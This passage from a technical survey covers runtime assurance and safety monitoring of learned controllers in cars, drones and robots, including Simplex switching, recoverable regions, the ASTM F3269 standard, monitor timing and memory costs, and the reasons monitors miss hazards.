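Correction works better than a handover when the learned controller's command is nearly right. If a car follows its route well but is going slightly too fast for the gap, a filter can reduce the acceleration and leave the steering alone, whereas a handover to full braking would end the trip. Correction also suits controllers that learn during operation, because they can keep acting and collecting experience.

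Handing over to a backup controller is better than filtering when the learned controller has failed completely. If the camera fails, a filter keeps the car just inside the safe set, but the learned controller still sets the direction. A backup controller can stop the car, and it can act even when the learned controller sends no command. Some recoveries require a planned manoeuvre, such as pulling over, that small corrections to single commands would not produce.

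Averaging the two controllers' commands avoids abrupt changes, but if one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues therefore consider such blending hard to verify.

### Two isolated domains on one computer

A decision module cannot protect the machine if it stops when the learned controller's software crashes. Nesti and colleagues run the module and the learned controller on one computer but separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides the hardware among several operating systems. The neural network runs under Linux in what they call the rich domain. The backup controller and the decision module run in the safe domain, which also controls the sensors and actuators used for safety. The hypervisor gives each domain its own processor cores and memory, and the domains exchange data only through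 fixed channels.

Nesti and colleagues first tested the design on a pendulum that a motorised arm has to keep upright. The learned controller was a network with 769 parameters, and the backup was a standard linear controller with a precomputed Lyapunov region. The decision module ran every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. If the network did not deliver a new command in time, the module could switch to the backup. When a strong push made the pendulum nearly unstable under the network, the backup took over, steadied the pendulum and returned control to the network.

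The whole loop, including the exchange between domains and the network's computation, took at most 3.98 ms in 10,000 measurements, just within the 4 ms cycle. But 10,000 cycles cover only 40 s of operation, so a longer run could well contain a late command. The system therefore needs to be able to switch away from the network when it is late.

The pendulum's decision module tested only the current state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next one. They omitted the prediction to save time because their region was well inside the true recoverable set and leaving it out never caused a problem in their experiments. They also simulated states on the region's edge with model parameters varied by 5%, and the backup controller recovered from all of them. These results are good evidence for the pendulum, but they do not provide the guarantee.

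The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor about 2 m wide. Its safe domain used only lidar distances, which arrived every 100 ms, and defined three zones around obstacles. In the outer two zones, it corrected the rover's speed by limiting it to 1.5 and 1 m/s. In the innermost, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The zones prevented a collision when the rover drove towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe domain triggered a stop within 100 ms.

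In a simulated attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands to up to 2 m/s. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, and the zones slowed it near the walls. This is weaker evidence than the frontal test because they had made the side zones small to avoid false alarms. They justified the small zones partly by the network's normal limit of 1 m/s, which the attack removed.

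### Recoverable regions that depend on the path

A region computed in advance has to allow for the worst conditions the machine may meet. The 2026 method by Jäger and colleagues enlarges the region by using information about the current situation. Their delivery robot must stay within 1 m of its planned path, and the positions from which its backup controllers can recover depend on how sharply the path curves.

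Before deployment, the possible curvatures are divided into narrow ranges, and reachability analysis computes a recoverable region for each. During operation, the decision module looks up which ranges occur on the next stretch of path and accepts a state only if it lies in the regions for all of those ranges. On a gentle left-hand bend, for example, the decision module can ignore the region for sharp right-hand bends. The analysis took about 100 minutes for each backup controller, but a decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, out of a 50 ms cycle.

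The robot also has two backup controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The module can start with the slower one and switch to the faster one when the robot is close enough to the path.

Jäger and colleagues reversed the steering commands for three seconds in 1,000 simulated runs with both backup controllers available. The module intervened at an average deviation of 0.44 m, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 m when it had only one of them. The robot never deviated by more than 0.97 m, so looking one cycle ahead was enough when the simulation used the same equations as the analysis.

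It was not enough on the real robot. The table gives the combined results for three backup controllers and three path curvatures, again with injected faults.

| How far ahead the module looked | Interventions | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one cycle) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

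Jäger and colleagues blame effects that their equations omit, such as wheel slip and slow actuators. Looking further ahead compensates for these effects by making the module intervene sooner. But they found the necessary look-ahead time by experiment, so the proof does not cover it. A detailed simulation had suggested that 0.5 s would be enough.

They then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot along an urban test track. The module used a lookahead of 0.6 s, shorter than the only setting that had produced no violations in the earlier tests. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the module intervened about once per run, not counting false triggers at the start and end. Three runs provide little evidence about rare failures, but they show that the method can leave a learned controller in charge most of the time.

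### Simplex for perception

The switching rule cannot protect against an obstacle that the learned detector has missed, so Perception Simplex adds a second, simpler detector to the safety layer. This detector groups lidar points by geometric rules, and Perception Simplex derives the minimum height at which it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at a given distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can stop for every obstacle that meets the minimum height. But the simple detector does not identify lanes, so the car may brake for something harmless beside the road.

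*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane boundaries. If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the learned system missed in the car's own lane, the safety layer brakes. If the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, it only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles further away. The safety layer can also send the learned planner a missed obstacle so that the planner can propose a new path. It then brakes only if the new path is unsafe too.

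In Simplex designs, the safety layer normally cannot use learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it to use a learned output only if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. An image-processing step that feeds the detector does not qualify, because an error there could disable both the detector and its replacement.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each design and a learned driving system that ignored a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex always stopped. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven. In a separate simulator, they tested replanning with a different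 planner, which completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane.

The improvement also adds a risk. If the lane boundaries are wrong, the safety layer may assign an obstacle directly ahead to the neighbouring lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case from the guarantee, arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They describe the added risk as marginal, but under their own formula it can be large. Suppose both learned functions fail, and the lane fault alone would cause an accident with a probability of 10%, while the missed obstacle would cause one with a probability of 90%. If the lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time, the probability of an accident is 10% with Perception Simplex and about 50% with Synergistic Simplex.

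Simultaneous failures are plausible in this test system because one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depends on the other, but a bad input could corrupt both. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although it still holds if obstacles move away from the car.

### What the guarantee rests on

Every version of Simplex needs a correct state estimate, a correct physical model, a working backup controller and computation that finishes on time. Small errors in any of these can matter. The table shows what happens if the car starts braking at 20 m/s when the measured gap to the obstacle is 33 m, which should let it stop 2 m short.

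| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| The measured gap is 1 m too large | The car stops 1 m from the obstacle |
| Braking starts after 0.4 s instead of 0.3 s | The car stops just as it touches the obstacle |
| The brakes deliver 7 m/s² instead of 8 | The car hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s |
| The brakes fail | The car hits the obstacle at 20 m/s |

Worst-case values in the switching rule can allow for the first three errors but not for failed brakes, so the backup controller needs its own fault detection and perhaps a second way to stop. The backup controller also has to be safe where it is used. Braking to a standstill, for example, has caused harm in some accidents on public roads.

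### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this architecture into requirements. The standards body ASTM first published it in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft, but allows for its use in crewed ones. The learned controller is an example of what the standard calls a complex function, meaning one that has not gone through the usual aviation assurance process. Four assured components surround it:

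- The input manager checks incoming data for validity and consistency.
- The safety monitor decides which controller is in charge.
- The switch passes on exactly one controller's output at a time.
- The recovery function is the backup controller, and a human may perform this role.

The designer has to determine the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, if a car's radar detects obstacles up to 70 m away, a system that relies on full braking covers a speed of 30 m/s, which requires a gap of 67 m, but not 31 m/s, which requires 71 m. The standard permits use of the system only within its coverage.

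ASTM also requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, to prevent harmful jolts during switching, and to detect failures of the four components. It recommends, but does not require, preventing chattering and keeping false alarms at an acceptable rate. It advises against using the architecture to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

The recovery function may use only assured data. Learned lane boundaries, as in Synergistic Simplex, would therefore have to pass the input manager's checks first, and a plausible but wrong boundary might pass them. The standard does not prescribe how to compute recoverable states or how large the safety margins must be. Designers have to justify both for each aircraft, with rigour that depends on how dangerous a failure of the complex function would be.

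## What monitoring costs in time, memory and energy

A monitor adds to the delay between a sensor reading and the end of a recovery. It also uses memory and energy, and can slow down the controller it monitors.

### Where the costs arise

A reading may already be old when it reaches the monitor, because a camera has to capture and send the image and another program may have to process it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, notes that stale observations can delay detection just as slow monitors can. If a monitor takes 1 ms to reach a verdict from a reading that is 100 ms old, a car travelling at 20 m/s has already moved about 2 m since the reading was taken. Checking the timestamp on each reading uses few resources, as does a heartbeat check, which raises an alarm when a component stops sending its regular signal.

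Computing the verdict takes processor time. If the monitor and the controller share a processor, the controller may have to wait in every cycle, even when nothing is wrong. If the controller also has to send the monitor extra messages for data collection, these may delay its commands and other traffic on the data bus. Timing tests of the controller alone are therefore weak evidence about its timing with a monitor attached.

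Past readings take up memory, and the monitor's hardware consumes energy and adds weight. On a drone, both shorten the flight.

### Why the slowest check matters most

In the braking example, the car covers 2 m every 0.1 s before the brakes act. A monitor that takes 0.1 s to respond therefore raises the limit from 33 to 35 m. The delay includes the wait for the next check as well as the computation. If a monitor checks the gap every 0.1 s and needs 0.05 s to compute the verdict, the alarm for a hazard that appears just after a check comes 0.15 s later, when the car has travelled another 3 m.

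Filtering out brief errors takes time too. Cheng and colleagues tested a rule under which their collision monitor, EvoEye, counts a collision as detected only after three risky frames in a row. The frames are 0.05 s apart, so the rule delays detection by 0.1 s. At the intersection, it raised the precision per run from 79.0% to 83.5%, but the monitor missed 8 of the 99 collisions instead of 1.

Average check times don't show the delays that matter. Suppose 95 out of 100 checks take 20 ms and the other five take 500 ms. The car travels 0.9 m in the average time of 44 ms, but 10 m during a slow check. At ten checks a second, a slow one occurs every two seconds on average. Real monitors can vary even more. On Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average one.

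Tests can reveal slow checks but cannot establish the worst case. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a monitor for a robot arm that carries out ten actions a second. In 500 measured steps, no computation missed its 100 ms deadline. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.6%, or one late verdict every 17 s on average. Engineers therefore need either a proven limit on the computing time or a safe response to a late verdict, such as the stored plan in black-box Simplex.

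This monitor takes 27 ms per check, but it runs in parallel with the arm's current action, so the controller waits only 0.008 ms on average. Each verdict still takes 27 ms, in which a car at 20 m/s would travel about half a metre.

### How much memory past readings need

A requirement about the present, such as a minimum gap, needs no past readings. A requirement about the last few seconds may need every reading in that window. A 5 s window at 100 readings a second contains 500 readings, which take up 2 KB at 4 bytes each. The method for moving minimums that Deshmukh and colleagues use often stores fewer, because it deletes values that can no longer become the minimum. But if the margins rise steadily, it cannot delete any, so engineers have to reserve space for all 500.

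This calculation fails if nobody knows how often readings will arrive. In *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2019) solve the problem for results that the monitor needs only at fixed times. They divide the window into buckets, one for each period between evaluations, and combine the readings in each bucket into one intermediate result.

Their example calculates a vehicle's average speed over the last 3 s once a second, so it needs three buckets, each containing a sum and a count:

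| Second | Speed readings | Bucket (sum, count) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 and 10.1 | (20.1, 2) |
| 2 | none | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 9.9 | (9.9, 1) |

The sums add up to 30 and the counts to 3, so the average is 10. When the next second begins, the monitor deletes the oldest bucket and adds an empty one. It needs the same amount of memory however many readings the sensor sends.

The number of buckets is the window's length times the evaluation rate. The Crazyflie monitor checks twice a second whether the drone has been moving away from its waypoint for five seconds, so it needs ten buckets, each containing one true-or-false value. RTLola's compiler can add up such numbers before deployment to calculate a memory limit for the whole monitor. Buckets work for sums, counts, averages, minimums and maximums, but not for medians, because the medians of two buckets do not determine the median of all their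 readings.

Monitoring a requirement that covers a whole flight can take little memory. A total since take-off, for instance, needs only one running sum. The barrier monitor by Cao and colleagues stores the latest barrier value, the evidence score and two running sums in which old changes gradually lose weight, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the run.

For other requirements, the memory a monitor needs has no fixed limit. If a drone must stay at least 5 m from every obstacle it has ever detected, the monitor has to store the position of each one, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. RTLola handles such cases with parameterised streams, which create a separate copy of a calculation for each object during operation. Engineers can set a maximum number of copies, and the monitor then deletes a copy whenever a new one would exceed it. This limits memory use but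 weakens the requirement, because the drone could approach an obstacle whose copy was deleted and trigger no alarm.

### Monitors on a 29 g drone

The Crazyflie drone has a recommended maximum payload of 15 g, which leaves little capacity for a separate monitoring computer. Baumeister and colleagues therefore ran their RTLola monitors on the drone's own microcontroller, where the monitor and the flight controller share 92 KB of RAM and 1 MB of flash memory for programs. To avoid running out of memory in flight, they extended the RTLola compiler to generate C code that reserves a fixed amount of memory in advance.

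Three monitors check the drone's flight, each against its own specification. The geofence monitor makes the drone land immediately if it leaves the permitted area. The tube monitor checks whether the drone stays close to its planned path, which can reveal early faults in the flight controller. The waypoint monitor checks that the drone reaches a series of points in the right order.

The team compiled each specification in two versions. The compact version uses parameterised streams with a maximum number of copies, and the unrolled version lists every copy as a separate stream.

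| Monitor | Version | Lines of specification | Flash | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Compact | 92 | 32.1 KB | 0.6 KB |
| Geofence | Unrolled | 483 | 50.8 KB | 1.0 KB |
| Tube | Compact | 111 | 33.6 KB | 3.6 KB |
| Tube | Unrolled | 344 | 47.0 KB | 1.2 KB |
| Waypoints | Compact | 37 | 13.8 KB | 0.3 KB |
| Waypoints | Unrolled | 100 | 21.2 KB | 0.4 KB |

The compact monitors use less RAM and flash than the unrolled ones, except that the compact tube monitor uses three times as much RAM. No compact monitor uses more than 4% of the drone's RAM or flash. The study does not report how much of either the flight controller leaves free.

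Baumeister and colleagues also flew an autonomous waypoint mission inside a net with the monitors on board, and the drone visibly deviated from its planned path. They did not measure the monitors' computing time or energy use. The results are good evidence that such monitors fit into memory, but they do not show how much the monitors slow the flight controller.

A small learned monitor would be harder to fit in memory. EvoEye's network has about 25,000 parameters, which take up about 100 KB at 4 bytes each. That is more than the Crazyflie's total RAM, although its flash memory could hold them.

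### Monitors on reconfigurable chips

Larger aircraft can carry a separate chip for the monitor, such as a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA can have a separate circuit for each check, so independent checks run at the same time.

Baumeister and colleagues (2019) translated RTLola specifications into FPGA circuits. One part of the circuit receives readings and schedules evaluations, and another calculates the results. A queue between them absorbs short bursts of data, but the monitor loses readings if they keep arriving faster than it can process them.

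Researchers tested a monitor on data from a simulated drone. It checked how often GPS readings arrived and compared the drone's reported speed with the speed calculated from its positions. Each evaluation took 4.28 µs on average. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves less than a tenth of a millimetre in that time. The monitor's chip drew 0.12 W when idle and 1.62 W when processing data. The prototype could calculate only with whole numbers, and supporting fractions would require larger circuits.

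Another test used 512 independent checks. The parallel circuit took at most 3.77 µs to respond, compared with 43.83 µs for a version that ran them one after another. At the highest data rate, the parallel version processed every reading, while the sequential version lost 89% of them. Both versions drew about 1.58 W.

Baumeister and colleagues later used this approach for superARTIS, an unmanned DLR helicopter that can carry 85 kg. They compiled three monitors: a 12-sided geofence, a set of plausibility checks on individual sensors, and a comparison of GPS data with measured acceleration. Each needed less than 600 bytes of memory but between 46% and 71% of the chip's look-up tables, the small units that carry out its logic. The three monitors would therefore not fit together on one such chip unless they shared circuits.

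According to the design software, each FPGA monitor draws about 0.15 W when idle and between 1.9 and 2.1 W at its peak. Baumeister and colleagues compare this with the Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, whose models draw between 1.1 and 2.7 W when idle and between 2.1 and 6.4 W at peak. The FPGA therefore saves the most energy when idle. At its peak, it draws about as much as the Raspberry Pi model with the lowest peak power.

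The separate chip shares neither processor time nor memory with the flight controller, so a slow check cannot delay a control command. A hypervisor provides similar separation on a shared computer. The monitor also needs a way to collect data without disturbing the aircraft. The helicopter's existing logger gathered sensor readings and position estimates and had enough spare capacity to pass them on. If a logger is too busy, the monitor can passively read the data lines that lead to the logger. Either way, a fault in those lines would leave the monitor without data.

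For scheduled checks, the separation adds a small delay because the monitor can report an alarm only when the next reading arrives. If readings arrive 100 times a second, the delay is up to 10 ms.

Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitors by replaying recorded flight data at its original speed through a computer identical to the one on the helicopter. The geofence monitor detected all 12 boundary crossings. The monitors could not influence the replayed flight, so the test provides evidence of their speed and detection but not of recovery.

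The monitoring tool R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, and Unobtrusive Unit) also runs on separate hardware aboard unmanned aircraft and checks requirements in a logic similar to STL. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* combines R2U2 with statistical analysis to monitor a neural network that follows a centreline.

### Comparing run times

Large learned monitors take much longer per check. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026) presents a vision-language model that uses video to warn drivers of danger. The table compares this model with several other monitors and with Mehmood and colleagues' reachability analysis for seven simulated robots. The last column shows how far a car at 20 m/s travels during one check.

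| Monitor | Time per check | Hardware | What the time includes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier monitor (Cao and colleagues) | 0.43 ms on average | Server processor | Barrier network (0.42 ms) and evidence score | 0.9 cm |
| Reachability analysis (Mehmood and colleagues) | 1.5 to 2 ms | Laptop | Bounds on future positions, for linear motion | 3 to 4 cm |
| Rules comparing a driving model's text and path (Yu and colleagues) | 2.1 ms (median) | One processor core | Comparison by fixed rules | 4 cm |
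| EvoEye (Cheng and colleagues) | 2.49 ms | Server processor | One risk estimate from five frames | 5 cm |
| AI judge comparing text and path (Yu and colleagues) | 93 ms (median) | Remote server | One judgement by the fastest judge | 1.9 m |
| Driver warnings (*Observe Before You Alert*) | About 180 ms | Desktop graphics card | One check of eight video frames | 3.6 m |

The low figures leave out work that other software has to do first. The barrier monitor gets exact values from a simulator, and EvoEye reads obstacles and predicted paths that Apollo has already calculated. *GARV* (2026), a method for checking robot plans, reports average checking times of 0.5 to 0.7 ms per plan and states that these exclude the time the language model needs and the time taken to prepare the plan for checking.

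Whether a monitor is fast enough also depends on the machine it monitors. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) gives typical control cycles of 1 to 10 ms for robots that handle objects and 10 to 100 ms for robots that move around. EvoEye fits easily into a driving system's cycle of 50 to 100 ms but would be too slow for the fastest robot arms. Faster hardware does not always help. EvoEye took 3.06 ms on a graphics processor, longer than on an ordinary processor, because transferring the data and starting the calculation took more time than the graphics processor saved in running such a small network.

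The reachability analysis was about as fast as the small learned monitors, but only because the robots' motion was linear. Henzinger and colleagues' local check for a satellite took just under 16 ms on average, and CORA took 33 s to complete a proof covering a whole range of starting states for a quadrotor.

The AI judge barely keeps up with the driving model, which produces a new path every 100 ms. At least one check in 20 took 161 ms or longer. This judge also had the most false alarms of the four that Yu and colleagues tested. A smaller, local model took 30.5 s per check, long enough for the driving model to produce about 305 new paths. The fixed rules are fast enough but had the lowest F1 score of the monitors compared.

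The driver-warning model runs once a second, so an alarm can come almost 1.2 s after a hazard appears. The car travels 24 m in that time. This delay is far too long for emergency braking but may be acceptable for a hazard that develops slowly. Ships usually allow more time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a hazard detector for autonomous vessels that completes a check every one to two seconds, including the exchange with a remote model. A ship at 5 m/s covers 5 to 10 m between checks.

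### Cheaper checks and what they give up

The simplest way to reduce a monitor's overhead is to check less often. Yu and colleagues suggest that a monitor may not need to check every path, because each one covers several seconds and overlaps with the next. But if the monitor checks only every tenth path, an unsafe change can go unchecked for almost a second, or nearly 20 m of travel. Cao and colleagues point out that a machine can also leave the safe set and return between two readings without the monitor detecting it.

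A monitor can also use a shorter history. With one frame instead of five, EvoEye's F1 score fell from 30.1% to 22.5% on the motorway and from 67.8% to 63.8% at the intersection. Seven frames also gave lower scores than five in both settings.

Developers can make large models faster by storing their weights with fewer bits. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines this with a faster attention calculation in a seven-billion-parameter model used to detect unusual road situations. A check then took about 500 ms, roughly a fiftieth of the original time. However, one of the compressed formats reduced recall to 10.6%, so the monitor missed about nine out of ten unusual situations. Developers therefore have to retest detection after compressing a model.

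A monitor can also reuse the controller's computation. *ReAP* (2026) describes two monitors for a robot. The first reads only the camera images and takes 9.72 ms. The second evaluates each proposed action before the robot carries it out, and adds 14.09 ms to the 67.07 ms that the controller needs to propose the action. Methods that compare several proposals need much more computation, because they repeat the most demanding step, which is generating a proposal. However, the second monitor works only with a controller whose proposals it can read.

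Engineers can also run demanding checks only in suspicious situations. In *RoboBRIDGE* (2026), a quick check runs throughout a robot's task, and a detailed diagnosis starts only if the quick check finds a failure. Suppose the quick check takes 2 ms and triggers a 100 ms diagnosis in 5% of cycles. Monitoring then takes 7 ms per cycle on average, but 102 ms when the diagnosis runs. The diagnosis also cannot catch hazards that the quick check misses. If the quick check detects 90% of hazards and the diagnosis confirms 95% of those, the two together detect 85.5%.

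RoboBRIDGE stops the robot before the diagnosis begins, which works well if the robot can safely stand still. A car at 20 m/s keeps moving, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time spent on diagnosis may lead to a collision. If the brakes wait for the diagnosis, the braking limit has to include the full 102 ms, even if the diagnosis rarely runs.

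## Why monitors miss unsafe states

A monitor can finish every check on time and still miss a hazard. The table lists six causes, each with an example from a car that brakes when the gap to an obstacle falls to 33 m.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The requirement omits the hazard | The rule covers obstacles ahead, but the car drifts into a cyclist beside it |
| The monitor and the controller share a fault | Both take the gap from a detector that has missed the obstacle |
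| The physical model is wrong | The road is wet, so the car needs more than 33 m |
| The event falls between checks | The monitor checks every half second, and the gap shrinks from 38 to 28 m in between |
| The alarm comes too late | The monitor warns a driver at 33 m, and the driver takes a second to brake |
| The calibration no longer fits | Engineers set the alarm threshold in daylight, but the car is driving at night |

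### Hazards that the requirement omits

A monitor generated from a formula detects only violations of that formula. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested such a monitor on the object detector YOLOv4 in the CARLA driving simulator. The paper's method, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), turns a requirement written in Signal Temporal Logic (STL) into a program that reads the detector's output. In this test, the requirement was that the detector report any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

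The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. Another 100 scenarios contained rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of these, and the monitor flagged 29 of those failures (93.5%). In one case, glare hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a tracked pedestrian had vanished without leaving the area. The samples are small, so the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%, and the monitor could raise false alarms in up to 3.6% of normal scenarios. Errors that the requirement does not mention, such as missed cyclists, did not count as failures.

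In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The requirement applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor had nothing to check. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification, not a failure of the monitor. The monitor did evaluate its formula correctly, and the distinction helps engineers identify which part to repair. But they propose a rule that the detector must never label a true pedestrian as a statue, and the monitor couldn't check this on a real road because it has no access to the true labels. Rewording the specification alone would not have closed the gap, and both cases should count as missed hazards in any judgement of the car's safety.

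A usable rule must use signals the monitor receives. It could flag a tracked object whose label changes from "pedestrian" to "statue", but this works only if the first label was correct. The car could also brake for any object in its path, whatever the label, but it would then stop for some harmless ones.

Yang and Wang look for missing rules before deployment by starting from a hazard analysis, then trying to make the rules fail with sensor faults, bad weather and unfamiliar conditions. They add rules for failures found during operation.

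A monitor's set of requirements can also be too narrow as a whole. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. They inserted faulty high-level commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or lose too much time. Conventional monitors checked the car's distance from other vehicles, time to collision and distance from the edge of the road. A command can pass all these platform safety checks and still make the mission impossible.

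Tsai and Hariri ran 108 simulations with each monitor. A conventional Simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a monitor. With another monitor, which predicted before each command whether the car could still complete its mission, the car completed 73%. This monitor also reduced the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

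The conventional monitor could not detect anything because it received no information about checkpoints or fuel. Of the 30 missions that still failed with the mission monitor, 24 also involved a failure of platform safety. The backup controller intervened in all 30, but slowing down and keeping to the lane was not enough to save them.

### Faults shared with the controller

A monitor that reads the same signal as the controller also receives any errors in that signal. FAME's monitor, for example, relied on the detector's own labels. Similarly, a check that compares a driving model's explanation with its planned path accepts an unsafe plan if both rest on the same mistake. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes Tesla crashes in which a system meant to detect degraded camera vision missed the problem or warned only immediately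 before impact.

Even a small shared weakness can make two detectors miss the same obstacle far more often. Suppose the controller's detector and the monitor's detector each miss one obstacle in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000. If a tenth of each detector's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as glare, and the rest are independent, both miss the same obstacle about once in 900.

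The fault can also occur before the detector, for example in the image-processing step. Bansal and colleagues bar the safety layer from using that step's output. Suppose an error in the step makes the detector miss an obstacle that would cause an accident in 90% of cases. If the safety layer used the same faulty data and the error misled it 30% of the time, the probability of an accident would rise from zero to 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.

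The best remedy is a monitor with its own source of information. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems, recommends combining sensors that work on different physical principles, such as cameras, lidar and radar, so that one modelling error is less likely to affect them all. These sensors can still fail together, since thick fog can impair both a camera and a lidar. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that monitors and planners may also share clocks, internal states or authority over the machine. It recommends that researchers test failed handovers and state which parts they assume to be independent.

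A monitor can correctly detect danger and still fail to prevent harm if it lacks the authority to change what the system does. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road. A monitor based on the Mobileye model requested braking, but the driving system selected its original plan because that plan had a higher score. The vehicle braked later and still hit the animals. A monitor's request to stop should therefore override the planner's proposals instead of competing with them.

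### A wrong physical model

The 33 m limit assumes that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s². On a wet road they might manage only 5 m/s², and the last safe gap at 20 m/s is then

2 + 0.3 × 20 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 2 + 6 + 40 = 48 m.

A monitor still set to 33 m brakes 15 m too late. The car covers 6 m before the brakes act, which leaves 27 m to the obstacle. It reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 27) = √130 ≈ 11 m/s,

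or about 41 km/h. The sensor measured the gap correctly and the monitor applied its rule correctly. On this road, a limit of 33 m is safe only up to about 16 m/s.

A monitor like ModelPlex would detect the weak braking, but only once the car brakes, and at 33 m that is too late. Using 48 m on every road would make the car brake unnecessarily early on dry ones. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues instead trained a safety filter that takes tyre-road friction as an input (*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, 2026). In simulation, it kept a car within the boundaries of 11 unfamiliar tracks at every friction level they tested. It also kept a full-size car within its boundaries in every test session near the limit of its grip. The filter is a neural network without a safety proof, and in those simulations it received the correct friction value, which a car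 on the road has to estimate.

The estimate may also be out of date. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) tests a simulated car that learns the friction of a stretch of road only after entering it, so a stopping manoeuvre that was safe on the previous stretch may end in a collision. Suppose that in the braking example the last 15 m before the obstacle are wet and the rest of the road is dry. A car that brakes at a measured gap of 33 m enters the wet part at 14.4 m/s and hits the obstacle at 7.6 m/s. Unless the monitor can rule out a wet patch ahead, it has to use the wet-road limit.

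Some monitors depend less on the model. *Dual Stress* (2026) presents one for a navigation controller and reports that, with the same alarm thresholds, the monitor's results barely changed when simulated friction was 25% lower or higher.

A slow departure from the model is harder to detect than a sudden one. Suppose another vehicle has constant speed in the model, and the speed sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s. Two successive readings may then differ by up to 0.2 m/s without contradicting the model. If the vehicle gains 0.1 m/s between readings, a monitor that compares only successive readings may accept every one, although the vehicle is 5 m/s faster after 50 steps. The method in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* checks the whole history of readings. If the true speed is constant, all readings must lie within 0.2 m/s of each other, and the accelerating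 vehicle soon breaks this condition.

### Events between checks

A monitor receives readings at separate moments, while the machine moves continuously. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from a cyclist while overtaking. The monitor reads 1.2 m twice, half a second apart. Between those readings, the distance falls to 0.97 m, and the monitor misses the violation.

Monitors often fill the gaps between sensor readings by interpolation, and *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) points out that the choice of method can affect the verdict. For example, a rule might forbid a robot from exceeding 15 m/s for 0.4 s or longer, and readings taken half a second apart might be 14, 16 and 12 m/s. If the monitor holds each reading until the next one arrives, it calculates that the robot was above the limit for 0.5 s, which breaks the rule. If it draws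 straight lines between the readings, it calculates 0.375 s, which is within the rule.

*Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) replaces the single guess about what happens between readings with a model that limits what can happen. If the distance to the cyclist can change no faster than 1 m/s, it could have fallen to 0.95 m between the two readings, so the monitor cannot rule out a violation. With a reading every 0.2 s, the lowest possible distance is 1.1 m, so the monitor can rule out a violation.

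*Offline and online energy-efficient monitoring of scattered uncertain logs* (2022) uses a bounding model to schedule the next reading and avoid unnecessary checks. If a car travelling at no more than 20 m/s is 133 m from a stationary obstacle, it can't reach the 33 m limit for another 5 s. However, the guarantee covers only the model's time steps, not every instant between them. The bounding model can also be wrong, for example if it leaves out a pedestrian who steps onto the road during those 5 s.

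### Alarms that come too late

A fault may take effect before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm, as in the runs where the robot arm left the workspace before the evidence score reached its threshold. Some alarms also come too late because recovery becomes impossible long before the failure is obvious.

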